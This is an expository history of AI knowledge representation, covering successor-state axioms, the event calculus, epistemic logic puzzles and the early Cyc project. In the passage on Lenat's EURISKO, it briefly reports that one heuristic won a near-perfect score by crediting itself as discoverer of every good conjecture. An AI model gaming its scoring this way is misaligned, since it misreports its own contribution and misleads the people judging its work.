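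So many people replied that Baker and Ginsberg opened *Temporal Projection and Explanation* by wondering what another reply could contribute. They suggested that abnormality should not depend on how a situation came about.

### Reiter's axiom

The solution that textbooks now usually teach gives up nonmonotonic logic at the point where the program reasons. As *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem* recounts, Andrew Haas had suggested in 1987 that one should write down, for each kind of change, which actions can produce it. If a robot was holding something and after one action no longer is, then the action was putting it down. In 1991 Reiter turned this into a general form, the successor-state axiom. With ↔ for "if and only if", a fluent F gets this one:

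F(result(a, s)) ↔ P(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬N(a, s))

P(a, s) covers all the ways in which action a can make F true, and N(a, s) all the ways in which it can make F false. So F is true after an action exactly when the action made it true, or it was true already and the action did not make it false. For the gun and its victim:

Loaded(result(a, s)) ↔ a = load ∨ (Loaded(s) ∧ a ≠ shoot)

Alive(result(a, s)) ↔ Alive(s) ∧ ¬(a = shoot ∧ Loaded(s))

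The first axiom now includes the fact that firing empties the gun. The second has no P because no action in the story brings anyone to life. The gun is loaded after the first action and is still loaded in s2, after the wait, because only shooting unloads it. The person is also alive in s2, so ¬Alive(s3) follows from the shoot action by ordinary deduction. The first axiom rules out the model in which the gun becomes unloaded without being fired.

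With 100 actions and 100 fluents, the 20,000 axioms shrink to about 200, with one successor-state axiom for each fluent and one precondition axiom for each action. The derivation also needed the fact that waiting is not shooting. Stating this for every pair of actions would take 4,950 more axioms, but a program can simply treat different names as different actions. According to Brachman and Levesque, the successor-state axioms are not unreasonably long either, because the length of each grows with the number of actions that affect its fluent, and most actions affect few fluents.

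The saving depends on a strong assumption that the axioms list every way in which each fluent can change. The person writing the axioms now makes this assumption, instead of the machine making it by default. Adding an action for unloading a gun by hand, for example, makes the existing axiom for *loaded* false. Brachman and Levesque propose that people write only the effects of actions and let a program assemble the successor-state axioms from them, then reassemble them when something changes. This preserves much of what McCarthy wanted from the Advice Taker.

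The other two problems remain. An axiom that gives the exact conditions for picking something up (the robot's hand is empty, the object is near and not too heavy) is false if the object is glued to the table. Whoever writes the axioms also has to foresee that moving a cup moves the spoon in it. The actions must also have definite effects. *Reasoning about Action and Change* (Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of shutting down a computer, which might work nine times in ten. One way to represent this is to assign a probability to each possible next state.

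A short list of axioms also does not guarantee quick reasoning. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, distinguished the representational frame problem, which successor-state axioms solve, from the inferential frame problem. A program that applies the axioms to each of 100 fluents after each of 50 actions makes 5,000 derivations, nearly all of which show only that a fluent did not change. Most practical programs instead keep one description of the present state and overwrite only the entries that an action changes. McDermott called this the "sleeping dog" strategy.

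### Events on a timeline

*Result* is good for asking what would happen if an action were performed, but much less suited to recording what did happen. Brachman and Levesque list limits of the basic situation calculus, including that it cannot express that an action has occurred, how long it took, or that two actions happened at once. Simultaneity can matter a lot. When two people lift both ends of a table at the same time, the outcome is different from when they lift one end after the other, especially, as Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues observe, if there is a glass of water on the table.

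The event calculus, which Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986, puts events on a single timeline. In a simplified version of the form that Murray Shanahan later gave it, the main axiom is:

Happens(e, t1) ∧ Initiates(e, f) ∧ t1 < t2 ∧ ¬Clipped(t1, f, t2) → HoldsAt(f, t2)

A fluent holds at a time if an earlier event started it and nothing has "clipped" it since, where clipping is defined by:

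Clipped(t1, f, t2) ↔ ∃e ∃t (Happens(e, t) ∧ t1 < t ∧ t < t2 ∧ Terminates(e, f))

Suppose John gives Mary the book in August, which initiates her having it. To determine whether she has it in December, the program searches for an event in between that terminates her having it. It finds none and concludes that she does. If someone then adds that Mary gave the book to Ann in October, the program finds this terminating event, called a clipping event, and withdraws its conclusion. One axiom replaces all the frame axioms, and events are treated as Davidson treated them, as things with their own times and participants.

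The default assumption that facts persist is in the ¬Clipped condition. Kowalski and Sergot wrote the event calculus as a logic program, which assumes there is no clipping event if it fails to find one. Shanahan's 1997 book, *Solving the Frame Problem*, used circumscription instead. It first assumes that no events happened beyond those in the story and that events have no effects beyond those in the axioms, and only then works out what holds when. Because no axiom lists unloading the gun as an effect of waiting, the gun stays loaded, which gives the right answer to the Yale shooting problem.

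All this treats an event as if it happened at a single point, but a wedding or a war takes time. James Allen had already worked out in 1983 how two intervals of time can relate to each other. This table shows seven of the thirteen possible relations. The other six are the first six in the table with the two intervals swapped, so "before" becomes "after".

| Relation | What it means for A and B |
|---|---|
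| A before B | A ends, there is a gap, then B begins |
| A meets B | B begins at the moment A ends |
| A overlaps B | A begins first and ends partway through B |
| A starts B | they begin together and A ends first |
| A during B | A begins after B and ends before it |
| A finishes B | A begins later and they end together |
| A equals B | they begin and end together |

Exactly one of the thirteen relations holds between any two intervals. A program can reason with them without dates by looking up pairs of relations in a table. If John's visit overlaps August and August meets September, then the visit is before September, because it ends before August does and September begins when August ends. Often the table leaves several possibilities open. If the visit overlaps August and August overlaps Mary's summer course, the visit may come before the course, meet it or overlap it. The program keeps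 all three possibilities until another fact rules one out.

### What matters about a teacup

By the late 1990s, logicians had several ways to state what actions change without listing what they don't, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the technical frame problem "more-or-less solved". Philosophers had meanwhile begun using the name for a wider problem. In 1978 Daniel Dennett asked how a creature with many beliefs can keep them roughly true as it acts, and he later called this a "new, deep epistemological problem" that AI research had uncovered. Jerry Fodor asked how a robot could tell which of its beliefs to reconsider after an action, and compared this to Hamlet's problem of when to stop thinking. Lormand (1998), however, described the philosophers' versions in *Frame Problem* as "merely superficially related" objections to computational models of mind.

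Fodor's question is hard because what is relevant depends on the task. When a robot takes the teacup out of the cupboard, it should notice that it can now fill the cup if it is making tea, or the patch of shelf where the cup stood if it is cleaning the cupboard. Fodor held that in principle anything a mind knows could turn out to be relevant to anything else. Successor-state axioms don't help with this, because the person writing them decides in advance which fluents matter to which actions.

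One reply is that a program can search everything it knows quickly. A search engine takes a fraction of a second to find the pages, out of billions, that mention both bananas and mandolins. But someone had to type in those two words, and Fodor's puzzle is how a mind comes to think of them in the first place.

McDermott and others answered that people don't solve the problem either. People often overlook consequences, as any novice chess player knows, so a machine with a rough rule about when to stop checking for them would be no worse off. Fodor replied that this doesn't settle when the machine should stop. His objection seems fair as a point about explanation, but it gives an engineer no reason to stop work, because a rule can be useful without a justification.

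An engineer might therefore write rules for what is relevant in each context. Hubert Dreyfus objected that the machine would first have to recognise the context by picking out its relevant features, which would require a wider context, and so on without end. He and Michael Wheeler wanted to replace stored descriptions of the world with skills adapted to a situation. Wheeler thought that the mobile robots Rodney Brooks built on similar principles were an example of the right approach, while Dreyfus thought that the early ones "finesse rather than solve" the problem.

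Language models have since made it hard to maintain, as Fodor did, that relevance is a fundamental barrier to a computational account of how minds form beliefs. They work by computation alone, and they usually pick out what matters across an open-ended range of subjects. However, they do this without a store of sentences and rules about which are relevant, so it remains open whether the kind of system Fodor had in mind, such as a knowledge base, could do the same.

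Fodor had one more objection, and it bears on ontology. The assumption that most things stay the same seems safe because, when someone acts, most things do. Fodor defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. Switching the fridge off then changes every particle in the universe, since each of them stops being a fridgeon. Stating this takes no more than one successor-state axiom:

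Fridgeon(x, result(a, s)) ↔ a = switchOn ∨ (Fridgeon(x, s) ∧ a ≠ switchOff)

Fridgeons therefore don't undermine the technical solution, but they do show that "most things stay the same" is true only relative to a choice of predicates. Nelson Goodman had made the same point about learning from examples in 1954, with the predicate "grue", which applies to green things before a certain time and to blue things after it. Every emerald examined before that time is grue as well as green, but nobody expects emeralds to turn blue. The default that things stay as they are works only because people who write knowledge bases choose predicates for colour and position over "fridgeon", which they do without thinking about it.

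## Knowledge about what others know, 1962 to 2003

In McCarthy and Hayes's telephone example, looking up a friend's number in the phone book changes only what the caller knows, so a program that plans the call has to reason about knowledge as well as telephones. Such reasoning is awkward to express in first-order logic.

The morning star and the evening star are both the planet Venus. In first-order logic, Visible(eveningStar) follows from Visible(morningStar) and morningStar = eveningStar, because one name can be replaced with the other. But Ann can know that the morning star is visible without knowing that the evening star is, because she may not have heard that they are the same planet. "Knows" also differs from "not", because the truth of "not A" depends only on whether A is true, whereas A and B can both be true while Ann knows only A.

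### Worlds that Ann cannot rule out

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), the philosopher G. H. von Wright began the modern formal study of such sentences in 1951. Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) then gave the account on which most later work builds. Someone who lacks information cannot tell which of several possible states of affairs, or worlds, is the actual one. If K(Ann, φ) means that Ann knows φ, where φ is any sentence, then:

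K(Ann, φ) is true in world w if and only if φ is true in every world that Ann, in w, cannot rule out.

Hintikka himself worked with consistent sets of sentences, and Saul Kripke gave the version with worlds and links between them its present form in 1963. This version explains why Ann can know that the morning star is visible without knowing that the evening star is. The morning star is visible in every world she cannot rule out, but in one of those worlds the evening star is a different body and is below the horizon. The drawback is that a name may now refer to different things in different worlds, so whoever writes the axioms has to decide which names can do this.

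Logicians then ask which general laws knowledge obeys. Four have standard names. The first is confusingly also K.

| Axiom | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| K | K(a, φ) ∧ K(a, φ → ψ) → K(a, ψ) | If a knows φ, and knows that φ implies ψ, then a knows ψ |
| T | K(a, φ) → φ | What a knows is true |
| 4 | K(a, φ) → K(a, K(a, φ)) | If a knows something, a knows that a knows it |
| 5 | ¬K(a, φ) → K(a, ¬K(a, φ)) | If a does not know something, a knows that a does not know it |

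Axiom K holds however the worlds are linked. T holds if no agent ever rules out the actual world. All four axioms hold if each agent's information sorts the worlds into groups, so that the agent can tell two worlds apart exactly when they are in different groups. Logicians call the system with these four axioms S5.

Logics of belief drop axiom T, since people believe things that are false, and replace it with a weaker axiom, D, which says that nobody believes a contradiction. *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) gives the example of Fred, who refuses to consider it possible that his son Harry takes drugs and so rules out the actual world, in which Harry does. Without T, a program can represent someone else's false belief, an ability that researchers later tested in language models.

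Fred's case is also a problem for axiom 5 as a law of knowledge. He does not know that Harry is drug-free, because it isn't true, so axiom 5 implies that he knows he doesn't know it. But he is sure that he does know it. Hintikka accepted axiom 4 but not axiom 5, and the textbook chapter *Epistemic logic* (2009) describes his system as the older modal logic S4 with "necessarily" reread as "knows". Computer scientists have mostly kept axiom 5, because by "knowledge" they usually mean whatever follows from an agent's information, and a wire or a memory chip does not hold false beliefs as Fred does.

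### Three children, two of them muddy

The account is most useful when agents reason about one another. For example, of three children, Ann, Bob and Carol, only Ann and Carol have mud on their foreheads. Each child can see the others' foreheads but not their own. Their father says, "At least one of you has mud on your forehead." He then repeatedly asks whether any of them knows if their own forehead is muddy, and they all answer truthfully and at the same time.

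Three digits describe a world, in the order Ann, Bob, Carol, with 1 for a muddy forehead and 0 for a clean one. The actual world is 101. Ann sees a clean Bob and a muddy Carol, so she cannot rule out 101 or 001. Bob cannot rule out 101 or 111, and Carol cannot rule out 101 or 100.

| Event | Worlds removed | Worlds left |
|---|---|---|
| Before the father speaks | | all eight |
| "At least one of you has mud" | 000 | 001, 010, 100, 011, 101, 110, 111 |
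| First question: all answer "no" | 001, 010, 100 | 011, 101, 110, 111 |
| Second question: Ann and Carol answer "yes", Bob "no" | 011, 110, 111 | 101 |

The first round of answers, all "no", removes the worlds with only one muddy child. In 100, for example, Ann would have seen two clean faces, known that she was the muddy one, and said "yes". With 001 removed, Ann has only 101 left, so she knows she is muddy. Carol reaches the same conclusion about herself because 100 has been removed. Bob still has two possible worlds, 101 and 111, until he hears the others say "yes" in the second round. If he were muddy too, they would have said "no" again.

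The father told the children something they could all see, yet without his statement they would answer "no" forever. With all eight worlds still possible, each child would always be unable to decide between two of them, so every child must answer "no", and the answers would rule out none of the worlds.

He changed what the children knew about one another's knowledge. Before he spoke, everyone knew that somebody was muddy, but not everyone knew that everyone knew it. Ann could not rule out 001, and in 001 Carol would see no mud and so could not rule out 000. So for all Ann knew, Carol thought it possible that nobody was muddy. The model must therefore include 000, even though all three children can see that it is not the actual world.

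If there are three muddy children, everyone knows that everyone knows that at least one child is muddy, but the chain breaks at the next step. A fact is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In terms of worlds, everyone knows φ if φ holds in every world one link away from the actual one, along any child's links. φ is common knowledge if it holds in every world reachable by any number of links.

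Fagin and colleagues stressed that the father's statement has this effect because it is public. If he had told each child the same thing in private, nothing would have changed. If each child had also hidden a microphone on the others, each would know that all had heard, but not that the others knew this. That would be enough to solve the puzzle with two muddy children, but not with three.

A more informative statement can leave the children knowing less in the end. If the father says "Ann has mud on her forehead", Ann answers "yes" at once, as she would in every remaining possible world, so Bob and Carol learn nothing from her answer and never find out whether their own foreheads are muddy.

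The philosopher David Lewis introduced common knowledge in 1969 to explain conventions. A driver who knows that red means stop is safe only if other drivers know it too, and know that she does. McCarthy described common knowledge as what "any fool" knows, which is close to what people who write common sense into machines want to capture. Common knowledge also matters in conversation. If Ann asks Bob what he thought of "the movie", Bob has to know which film she means, Ann has to know that he knows, and Bob has to know that she knows this. Otherwise, he can't be sure how she will take his answer.

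### Two generals and a messenger

Common knowledge can be impossible to achieve. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, discussed a puzzle that computer scientists already used to illustrate the problem of unreliable networks. Two generals are camped on opposite sides of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses. They have no prior plan, and neither will attack without being sure that the other will. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture.

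General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives. A doesn't know it arrived, so B sends back an acknowledgement. B doesn't know whether the acknowledgement arrived, and knows that A will not attack without it. A can acknowledge the acknowledgement, but each message that arrives adds only one more level to what the generals know about each other's knowledge.

A cleverer exchange of messages would not help. Suppose some exchange ends in an attack after several deliveries. Whoever sent the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, and so would attack even if it were lost. Since the generals attack only together, the other must also attack without it. The last message was therefore unnecessary, and by the same argument so was every message before it. The generals would then attack after no messages at all, which contradicts the assumption that nobody attacks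 in that case.

Halpern and Moses proved two general results that explain this. The first is that whenever the generals attack under a correct plan, it is common knowledge that they are attacking. The second is that if messages may always fail to arrive, sending them cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have become so without them. Together these imply that under a correct plan, neither general ever attacks, even on a night when every message gets through. The second result still allows common knowledge that does not depend on messages. If both generals can see the same reliable clock, then at five o'clock it is common knowledge that it is five o'clock.

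People and computers coordinate by settling for less than full common knowledge. A general who would accept a 99 per cent chance that the other will join the attack could attack after a few messages. Halpern and Moses argued that full common knowledge has to arise for everybody at the same instant, which practical networks cannot guarantee. They defined weaker states that real networks can reach, such as one in which everyone comes to know a fact within a fixed time of one another.

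### Announcements and telephone numbers

Hintikka's logic describes what people know at one moment. It has no formulas for the steps in the muddy children table, where someone crosses out worlds. Dynamic epistemic logic adds them. The formula [φ!]ψ means that if someone truthfully announces φ to everybody, then ψ is true afterwards. To evaluate it in a world where φ is true, one deletes every world where φ is false, along with its links, and checks ψ in what remains. The father's statement is one such update, and each round of answers is another.

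A true announcement can become false because it was made. After the first question, the children in effect announce that none of them knows whether they are muddy. This is true when they say it, but Ann and Carol learn from it whether they are muddy.

Jan Plaza gave a logic of this kind in 1989. One of its laws shows how to push an announcement inward past "knows":

[φ!]K(a, ψ) ↔ (φ → K(a, [φ!]ψ))

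If φ is true, someone will know ψ after φ is announced if and only if they know now that announcing φ would make ψ true. Applying such laws repeatedly turns any sentence with announcements into one without them, so the new operator is only a convenience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this is no longer so once the language also has common knowledge. The operator also assumes a perfect public announcement, which the generals lack. To handle whispers and suspicions, Alexandru Baltag, Lawrence Moss and Sławomir Solecki (1998) added a second set of possibilities for the events each person thinks may have taken place.

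Robert Moore had approached change from the side of planning. Most planning programs assumed that the agent knew everything relevant. Moore (1985), in *A Formal Theory Of Knowledge and Action*, pointed out that an agent without complete knowledge must check whether it has the information that a plan requires, as well as whether the plan is physically possible. To dial a friend's number, it is not enough to know that the friend has one. The difference lies in the order of "knows" and "there is":

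K(caller, ∃n Number(friend, n))

∃n K(caller, Number(friend, n))

The first sentence is true of anyone who knows that the friend has a telephone. The second is true only if the same number is the friend's in every world the caller cannot rule out, and the caller can dial only when that condition is met. The caller can still plan the call before knowing the number, by working out that looking in the phone book will make the second sentence true.

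To derive such plans, Moore treated the possible worlds as the situations of the situation calculus and wrote the links between them as an ordinary predicate. "The caller knows φ in s" becomes "φ holds in every situation that the caller cannot tell from s", which is plain first-order logic. The new notation could be translated into the old, as Hayes had found with frames. This translation also allowed the later solution to the frame problem to cover knowledge. Richard Scherl and Hector Levesque, in work published in full in 2003, gave the links a successor-state axiom. After an action, the situations an agent cannot rule out are the results of that same action in the situations it could not rule out before, minus any that conflict with what it has just observed. The agent still knows what it knew about things the action does not affect, and nobody has to write an axiom to say so.

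### Knowing everything that follows

If Ann knows some sentences, they are true in every world she cannot rule out. Anything they entail is also true in all those worlds, so by the definition she knows it. Logicians call this consequence *logical omniscience*. Someone who knows the rules of chess would know whether White has a winning strategy, and a codebreaker who knows a large number would know its prime factors.

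Logical omniscience does no harm in the muddy children puzzle, because the story assumes perfect reasoners. It also doesn't matter to an engineer who uses "knows" for the information a component has, whether or not the component could use it. It matters a great deal for people, and for any program that has to act on what it can work out in time. Hintikka proposed two solutions, but Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, argued that both fail. Jago added that a third, from the philosopher M. J. Cresswell, has to be repaired, and that the repaired version treats knowledge as a relation to sentences, the kind of model that defenders of possible worlds often criticise.

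Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, compared four repairs:

| Repair | Ann knows φ if |
|---|---|
| List of sentences | φ is on her list |
| Awareness | φ is true in every world she cannot rule out, and she is aware of φ |
| Impossible worlds | φ is true in every world she cannot rule out, including worlds that break the laws of logic |
| Bounded reasoning | her reasoning procedure, given φ, answers "yes" |

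The list removes any connection between what Ann knows and what follows from it. Awareness keeps part of that connection, because Ann still cannot know anything that is false in a world she considers possible. But someone has to specify what she is aware of, and may include "p and q" while leaving out "q and p". With impossible worlds, Ann can fail to know a theorem because she allows for a world where it is false. Logic does not determine what is true in such a world, so someone has to specify that too. Bounded reasoning at least explains that she misses a conclusion because her procedure ran out of time or did not attempt the derivation. But one can no longer say what she knows without running or analysing the procedure.

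Halpern and Pucella recount the result that all four repairs, in their most general forms, can represent an agent who knows exactly the sentences on any finite list. None of the axioms K, T, 4 and 5 remains valid, and the only valid sentences are those of ordinary propositional logic. Requiring Ann to consider at least one logically possible world restores some constraints. Under awareness or impossible worlds, for example, she can no longer know both p and not p. The repairs also stop being equivalent under this requirement, so the choice between them depends on why the agent isn't logically omniscient.

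One can also weaken the logic itself, as the four-valued semantics for frame languages did. The agent still knows everything that follows from what it knows, but less follows in the weaker logic. I don't think these approaches form a single theory of what limited reasoners know, and Fagin and colleagues did not look for one. They held that different applications need different notions of knowledge. Cyc's builders took a more practical course and put an agent's beliefs in a separate context.

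### The second agent

Even if the reasoners are perfect, a program still has to compute the answers. If it already has the whole model, as in the muddy children puzzle, it can check a sentence quickly. Fagin and colleagues give a method whose running time is proportional to the size of the model times the length of the sentence. But the model may be huge. The puzzle requires eight worlds for three children and more than a billion for thirty.

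A knowledge base usually has no such model. It has only sentences, and to determine whether another sentence follows from them, a program must test whether they can all be true in some model together with that sentence's negation. For one agent with all four axioms, testing whether a sentence can be true is NP-complete, as it is for propositional logic without "knows", because any sentence that can be true is true in some model with no more worlds than the sentence has symbols. Nesting adds nothing, since "Ann knows that Ann knows" is equivalent to "Ann knows".

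"Ann knows that Bob knows that Ann knows" cannot be reduced to a statement with fewer layers, and each further layer can require new worlds. With two agents, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete. A program can solve it with memory bounded by a fixed power of the sentence's length, but it may need exponential time, and most researchers expect that no method can always avoid this. Adding more agents leaves the problem in the same class, but adding common knowledge makes it EXPTIME-complete, which means that no method can solve every case in time bounded by a fixed power of the sentence's length.

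## Cyc and the attempt to write down common sense, 1984 to 1995

Logicians had tested their accounts of change and knowledge on tiny worlds, such as a gun and its victim or three children with mud on their foreheads. Hayes had asked for all of everyday physics to be written down, but by 1984 hardly anyone had attempted anything on that scale. That year Douglas Lenat left Stanford for the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium of American companies in Austin, Texas, to write down everyday physics and the rest of common sense. He named the project Cyc, after a syllable of "encyclopedia". He knew it would probably fail, but said in the profile *Doug Lenat* that few people ever get a 2 to 10 per cent chance of changing how the world works, and that anyone who gets one should take it.

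### Two programs that ran out of ideas

Lenat came to common sense through mathematics, with his 1976 doctoral project, AM (Automated Mathematician). AM started with 115 concepts, mostly about sets, and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb for finding concepts worth exploring. It scored possible tasks by how promising they looked and worked on the highest-scoring ones first. One heuristic was to take an interesting function and collect the inputs that give extreme outputs. For the function that counts a number's divisors, this leads to the numbers with only two divisors, which are the primes. AM also reached Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. After that it found less and less, and eventually printed a warning that no remaining task scored above 200.

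Lenat's next program, EURISKO, could also invent heuristics and revise the ones it had. Each morning Lenat threw out its bad ideas. With its help, he won a 1981 tournament of a space-battle game, using a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured. He won again in 1982, after the organisers changed the rules. But one of EURISKO's heuristics earned a nearly perfect score by adding its own name to the discoverers of every good conjecture. Like Lenat's previous program, EURISKO eventually stopped producing useful new ideas.

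In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford attributed this to how little the two programs knew at the start. The programs probably had enough methods, but were like a campfire that dies because it is too small and too far from the nearest trees. People usually learn something new by finding something similar they already know and noting the differences. Lenat and two colleagues had given the example of a child who asks whether a Volkswagen will grow up to be a big car. A learner who knows very little has little to compare new things with.

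Lenat and John Seely Brown had offered another diagnosis in 1984. They argued that AM did well because it stored its concepts as short Lisp programs. A small change to such a program often gives another meaningful mathematical function, whereas a small change to a heuristic usually gives nonsense. This suggested that AM needed a better notation for heuristics, and that common-sense knowledge would have helped very little. But Lenat had already tried a better notation in EURISKO, which gave him some reason to look elsewhere.

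### What expert systems did not know

Feigenbaum had come to a similar view from expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules of thumb to one kind of problem. He had helped to build Dendral, which works out how the atoms of a molecule are joined. For the formula C₂₀H₄₃N there are nearly 43 million candidate structures. Basic rules about chemical bonds cut these to under 15 million, and rules for reading a mass spectrum, with some further chemistry, cut them to about a million. When the team added rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance, only one candidate remained. This last step also relied on new measurements, but Dendral could not have used them without the rules. Lenat and Feigenbaum concluded from such cases that a program performs a hard task well mainly because of the specific knowledge it contains about that task. They called this the Knowledge Principle.

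Expert systems were also brittle. A skin disease program might diagnose measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots on its body. If someone accidentally drilled a hole through the base plate of a milling machine, most people would see that the machine could still take large parts, but not small ones that might fall through. A program for scheduling the factory's machines could not infer this, because its builders never included the fact that the plate is a solid slab that holds things up.

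Lenat and Feigenbaum's Breadth Hypothesis was that people cope with unexpected situations by falling back on increasingly general knowledge or by drawing analogies with other fields. An engineer faced with an unfamiliar circuit may try what works on electrical devices in general, such as switching it off and on, or on mechanical ones, such as hitting it. Lenat and Feigenbaum admitted that they had less evidence for this than for the Knowledge Principle. In response, they proposed a third hypothesis, Empirical Inquiry, that the way to settle such questions is to build large programs and see what surprises turn up.

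### A million frames by hand

If a system can learn only things close to what it already knows, somebody has to supply its first large stock of knowledge. Lenat and Feigenbaum proposed three stages. In the first, people would enter knowledge by hand until the system knew enough to read. In the second, it would learn mostly from text, which would be faster. In the third, having caught up with what humanity knows, it would have to make its own discoveries. They expected the first two stages to take about a decade each.

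Lenat, Mayank Prakash and Mary Shepherd had published a detailed plan in 1985. Their group would first represent about 400 articles from a one-volume desk encyclopedia, chosen to be as different as possible. From 1988 to 1993, between 10 and 50 less specialised staff would add the other 30,000 or so by "copy and edit". To enter Britannia metal, for example, someone would copy the entry for pewter and change what differed. Most articles were one paragraph long, and at one paragraph per person per day the job would take about 150 person-years. In 1985, each article needed dozens of new pieces of common sense. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd assumed that the rate would fall to about one new piece for every ten articles after the first few thousand articles.

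By 1987 the estimate was just under a million frames, to be entered in a decade for about 50 million dollars and two centuries of individual work. Lenat and Feigenbaum pointed to three separate calculations that gave similar answers:

| Basis | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Encyclopedia | 30,000 articles × 30 frames = 900,000 |
| Minsky's estimate of human memory | 4 lasting memories an hour × 200,000 hours to adulthood = 800,000 |
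| EDR, a Japanese dictionary project | 200,000 words × 1 frame in each of a few languages |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since each row contains a number that somebody guessed, such as four memories an hour rather than forty. The target also changed. In 1990 Lenat and others wrote of something like a hundred million axioms. Five years later Lenat reported about a million, after roughly a hundred person-years of work, and described a million as what it would take to start learning from text. The figures are hard to compare because frames and axioms are different units, and Lenat came to regard the exact count as a distraction, because one general axiom can replace many specific ones.

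### Coke, and what the encyclopedia left out

The group's first article was three sentences on coke, the fuel. It described coke as a hard, grey, porous substance, mostly carbon, that people make by heating bituminous coal without air and use to extract metals from ore. Lenat and colleagues entered these facts and then tried to move each one to the most general concept for which it held. "Hard" was an immediate problem, because coke is hard for a solid fuel but not compared with steel. "Grebes have small wings", a sentence about a family of water birds, was worse. It had six possible readings, including that the wings are small compared with a metre stick or with the wings of most water birds. The intended reading was that a grebe's wings are small relative to its body, compared with the same ratio in other water birds. The group gave each reading its own relation.

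Moving facts up to more general concepts often made later entries easier to write. The entry for irrigation began with a long description of how water gets to the plants, and nearly all of it applied to transporting anything. With that description filed under transport, entries for evaporation, clouds and rain took little extra work.

The group then wrote down what the coke article assumed its readers knew. For example, half a piece of coke is still coke, just as half a spoonful of peanut butter is still peanut butter. People group fuels by what they do, not by how they look. Nobody would turn coal and ore into metal unless the metal were worth more than what went into it, which the article never mentions. Explaining one such fact required others, but the chain usually ended fairly soon in facts about everyday physics, economics and what people want.

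John McCarthy had supplied the example "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." A reader concludes that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard of his death, though neither sentence states either fact. The first conclusion follows from the general knowledge that people react only to events they know about and that dead people can't know anything. For the second, the Cyc group added that the doings of famous people become widely known, particularly to their rivals. Nobody would expect Wellington to have heard if Napoleon's barber had died on the island that day. To explain why news of famous people spreads, the group had to write down that listeners are curious and that tellers like to seem important.

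This work led to the project's first change of course. In 1985 the encyclopedia's contents were still the main product, and the group expected most of the common sense to emerge during the first few hundred articles. By 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum considered what the writers had left unstated much more important than what they had written. They still went through the encyclopedia sentence by sentence, but now mainly to find out what a reader needs to know already. Lenat later called this automating the "white space" in documents. The change was sensible, since a machine that understood the white space could in principle read the articles for itself. But it also left the project without an obvious end point, because there is no list of everything an encyclopedia assumes, as there is of its articles.

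### One question, step by step

Lenat and colleagues worked through an example of how this knowledge might help an expert system. A doctor enters the following rule:

IF AskedInInterview(doctor, patient, "Do you have x?") gives "yes", THEN Has(patient, x)

The rule looks fine to a person, who knows about doctors, patients and questions. The program lacks that knowledge, so the rule might as well be "if F083(A, B, C) gives D, then F002(B, C)". Some wrong diagnoses will come from patients who lied or misheard, and after each one somebody has to add an exception by hand.

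Cyc prompts the doctor to define each unfamiliar term by pointing to a concept already in the system. The doctor finds Querying, under Communicating, and enters AskedInInterview as a kind of querying. Then someone asks Cyc for all the ways an interview question can fail, which in the frame language of 1985 is a request for the value of a slot called *allWaysItFails*.

1. The frame for AskedInInterview has no such slot. It has only the link to Querying.
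2. Every slot has a frame of its own. The one for *allWaysItFails* gives a method, which is to break the activity into steps and collect the ways in which each step can fail.
3. Cyc assembles the steps from the more general frames above AskedInInterview. One person sends a message, the other searches their memory and sends a message back, and the first has to remember the reply.
4. None of these steps has a list of ways to fail either. The frame for that slot gives another method, which is to take the conditions the step requires and negate them.
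5. Communicating requires that the receiver can understand the message and that the sender wants to send it. Remembering requires an accurate memory. Cyc finds no method for deriving further conditions, so it stops and negates these.

The result is six exceptions, because each of the three conditions can fail in two places:

| Condition | Where the question fails | Where the answer fails |
|---|---|---|
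| The receiver understands | The patient misunderstands the question | The doctor misunderstands the reply |
| The sender wants to communicate | The doctor does not really want to ask | The patient does not want to tell the truth |
| Memory is accurate | The patient misremembers the facts | The doctor misremembers what the reply meant |

Cyc can also infer that one of these is unlikely. Patients receive a service from doctors, so a doctor has little reason to mislead them with the question.

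This is a partial answer to the qualification problem. Nobody can list every condition for an action to work, but a program can generate many of them from conditions that people entered for a different purpose. It finds only what follows from those entries. To foresee that a patient might be deaf and that a doctor might take the silence for "I don't know", Cyc would need another frame about how people begin a conversation. Lenat and colleagues did not think any list could be complete, since one can always look a level deeper, but they expected each level to turn up less likely events. The example shows only the few frames it needs, so it leaves open whether Cyc would find the same six exceptions as quickly among a million frames, where many other conditions would match.

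### From frames to logic

The frames themselves were the next thing to change. CogSci Summaries reproduces a short one from the book that Lenat and R. V. Guha published on Cyc in 1990:

Texas
- capital: (Austin)
- residents: (Doug, Guha, Mary)
- stateOf: (UnitedStatesOfAmerica)

Each line relates Texas to something else, so a program can look up an answer very quickly. But a slot joins only two things, so it can't express "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio". "Bill is either a terrific fisherman or a terrific liar" doesn't fit in Bill's frame either, because neither half is known to be true by itself. For facts that held only for a time, the builders made a separate frame for each period of a person's life. If Mary believed that Fred was a plumber, they made another frame for Fred as Mary saw him. They then had to keep all the versions in sync.

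By 1989 the group had added a language of logical constraints on top of the frames, and by 1995 logic had become the basis. Lenat described the result as first-order logic with second-order extensions. In the later notation of CycL, Cyc's language, some assertions look like this:

(isa Lump1 PeanutButter)

(genls PeanutButter Food)

(between Austin Dallas SanAntonio)

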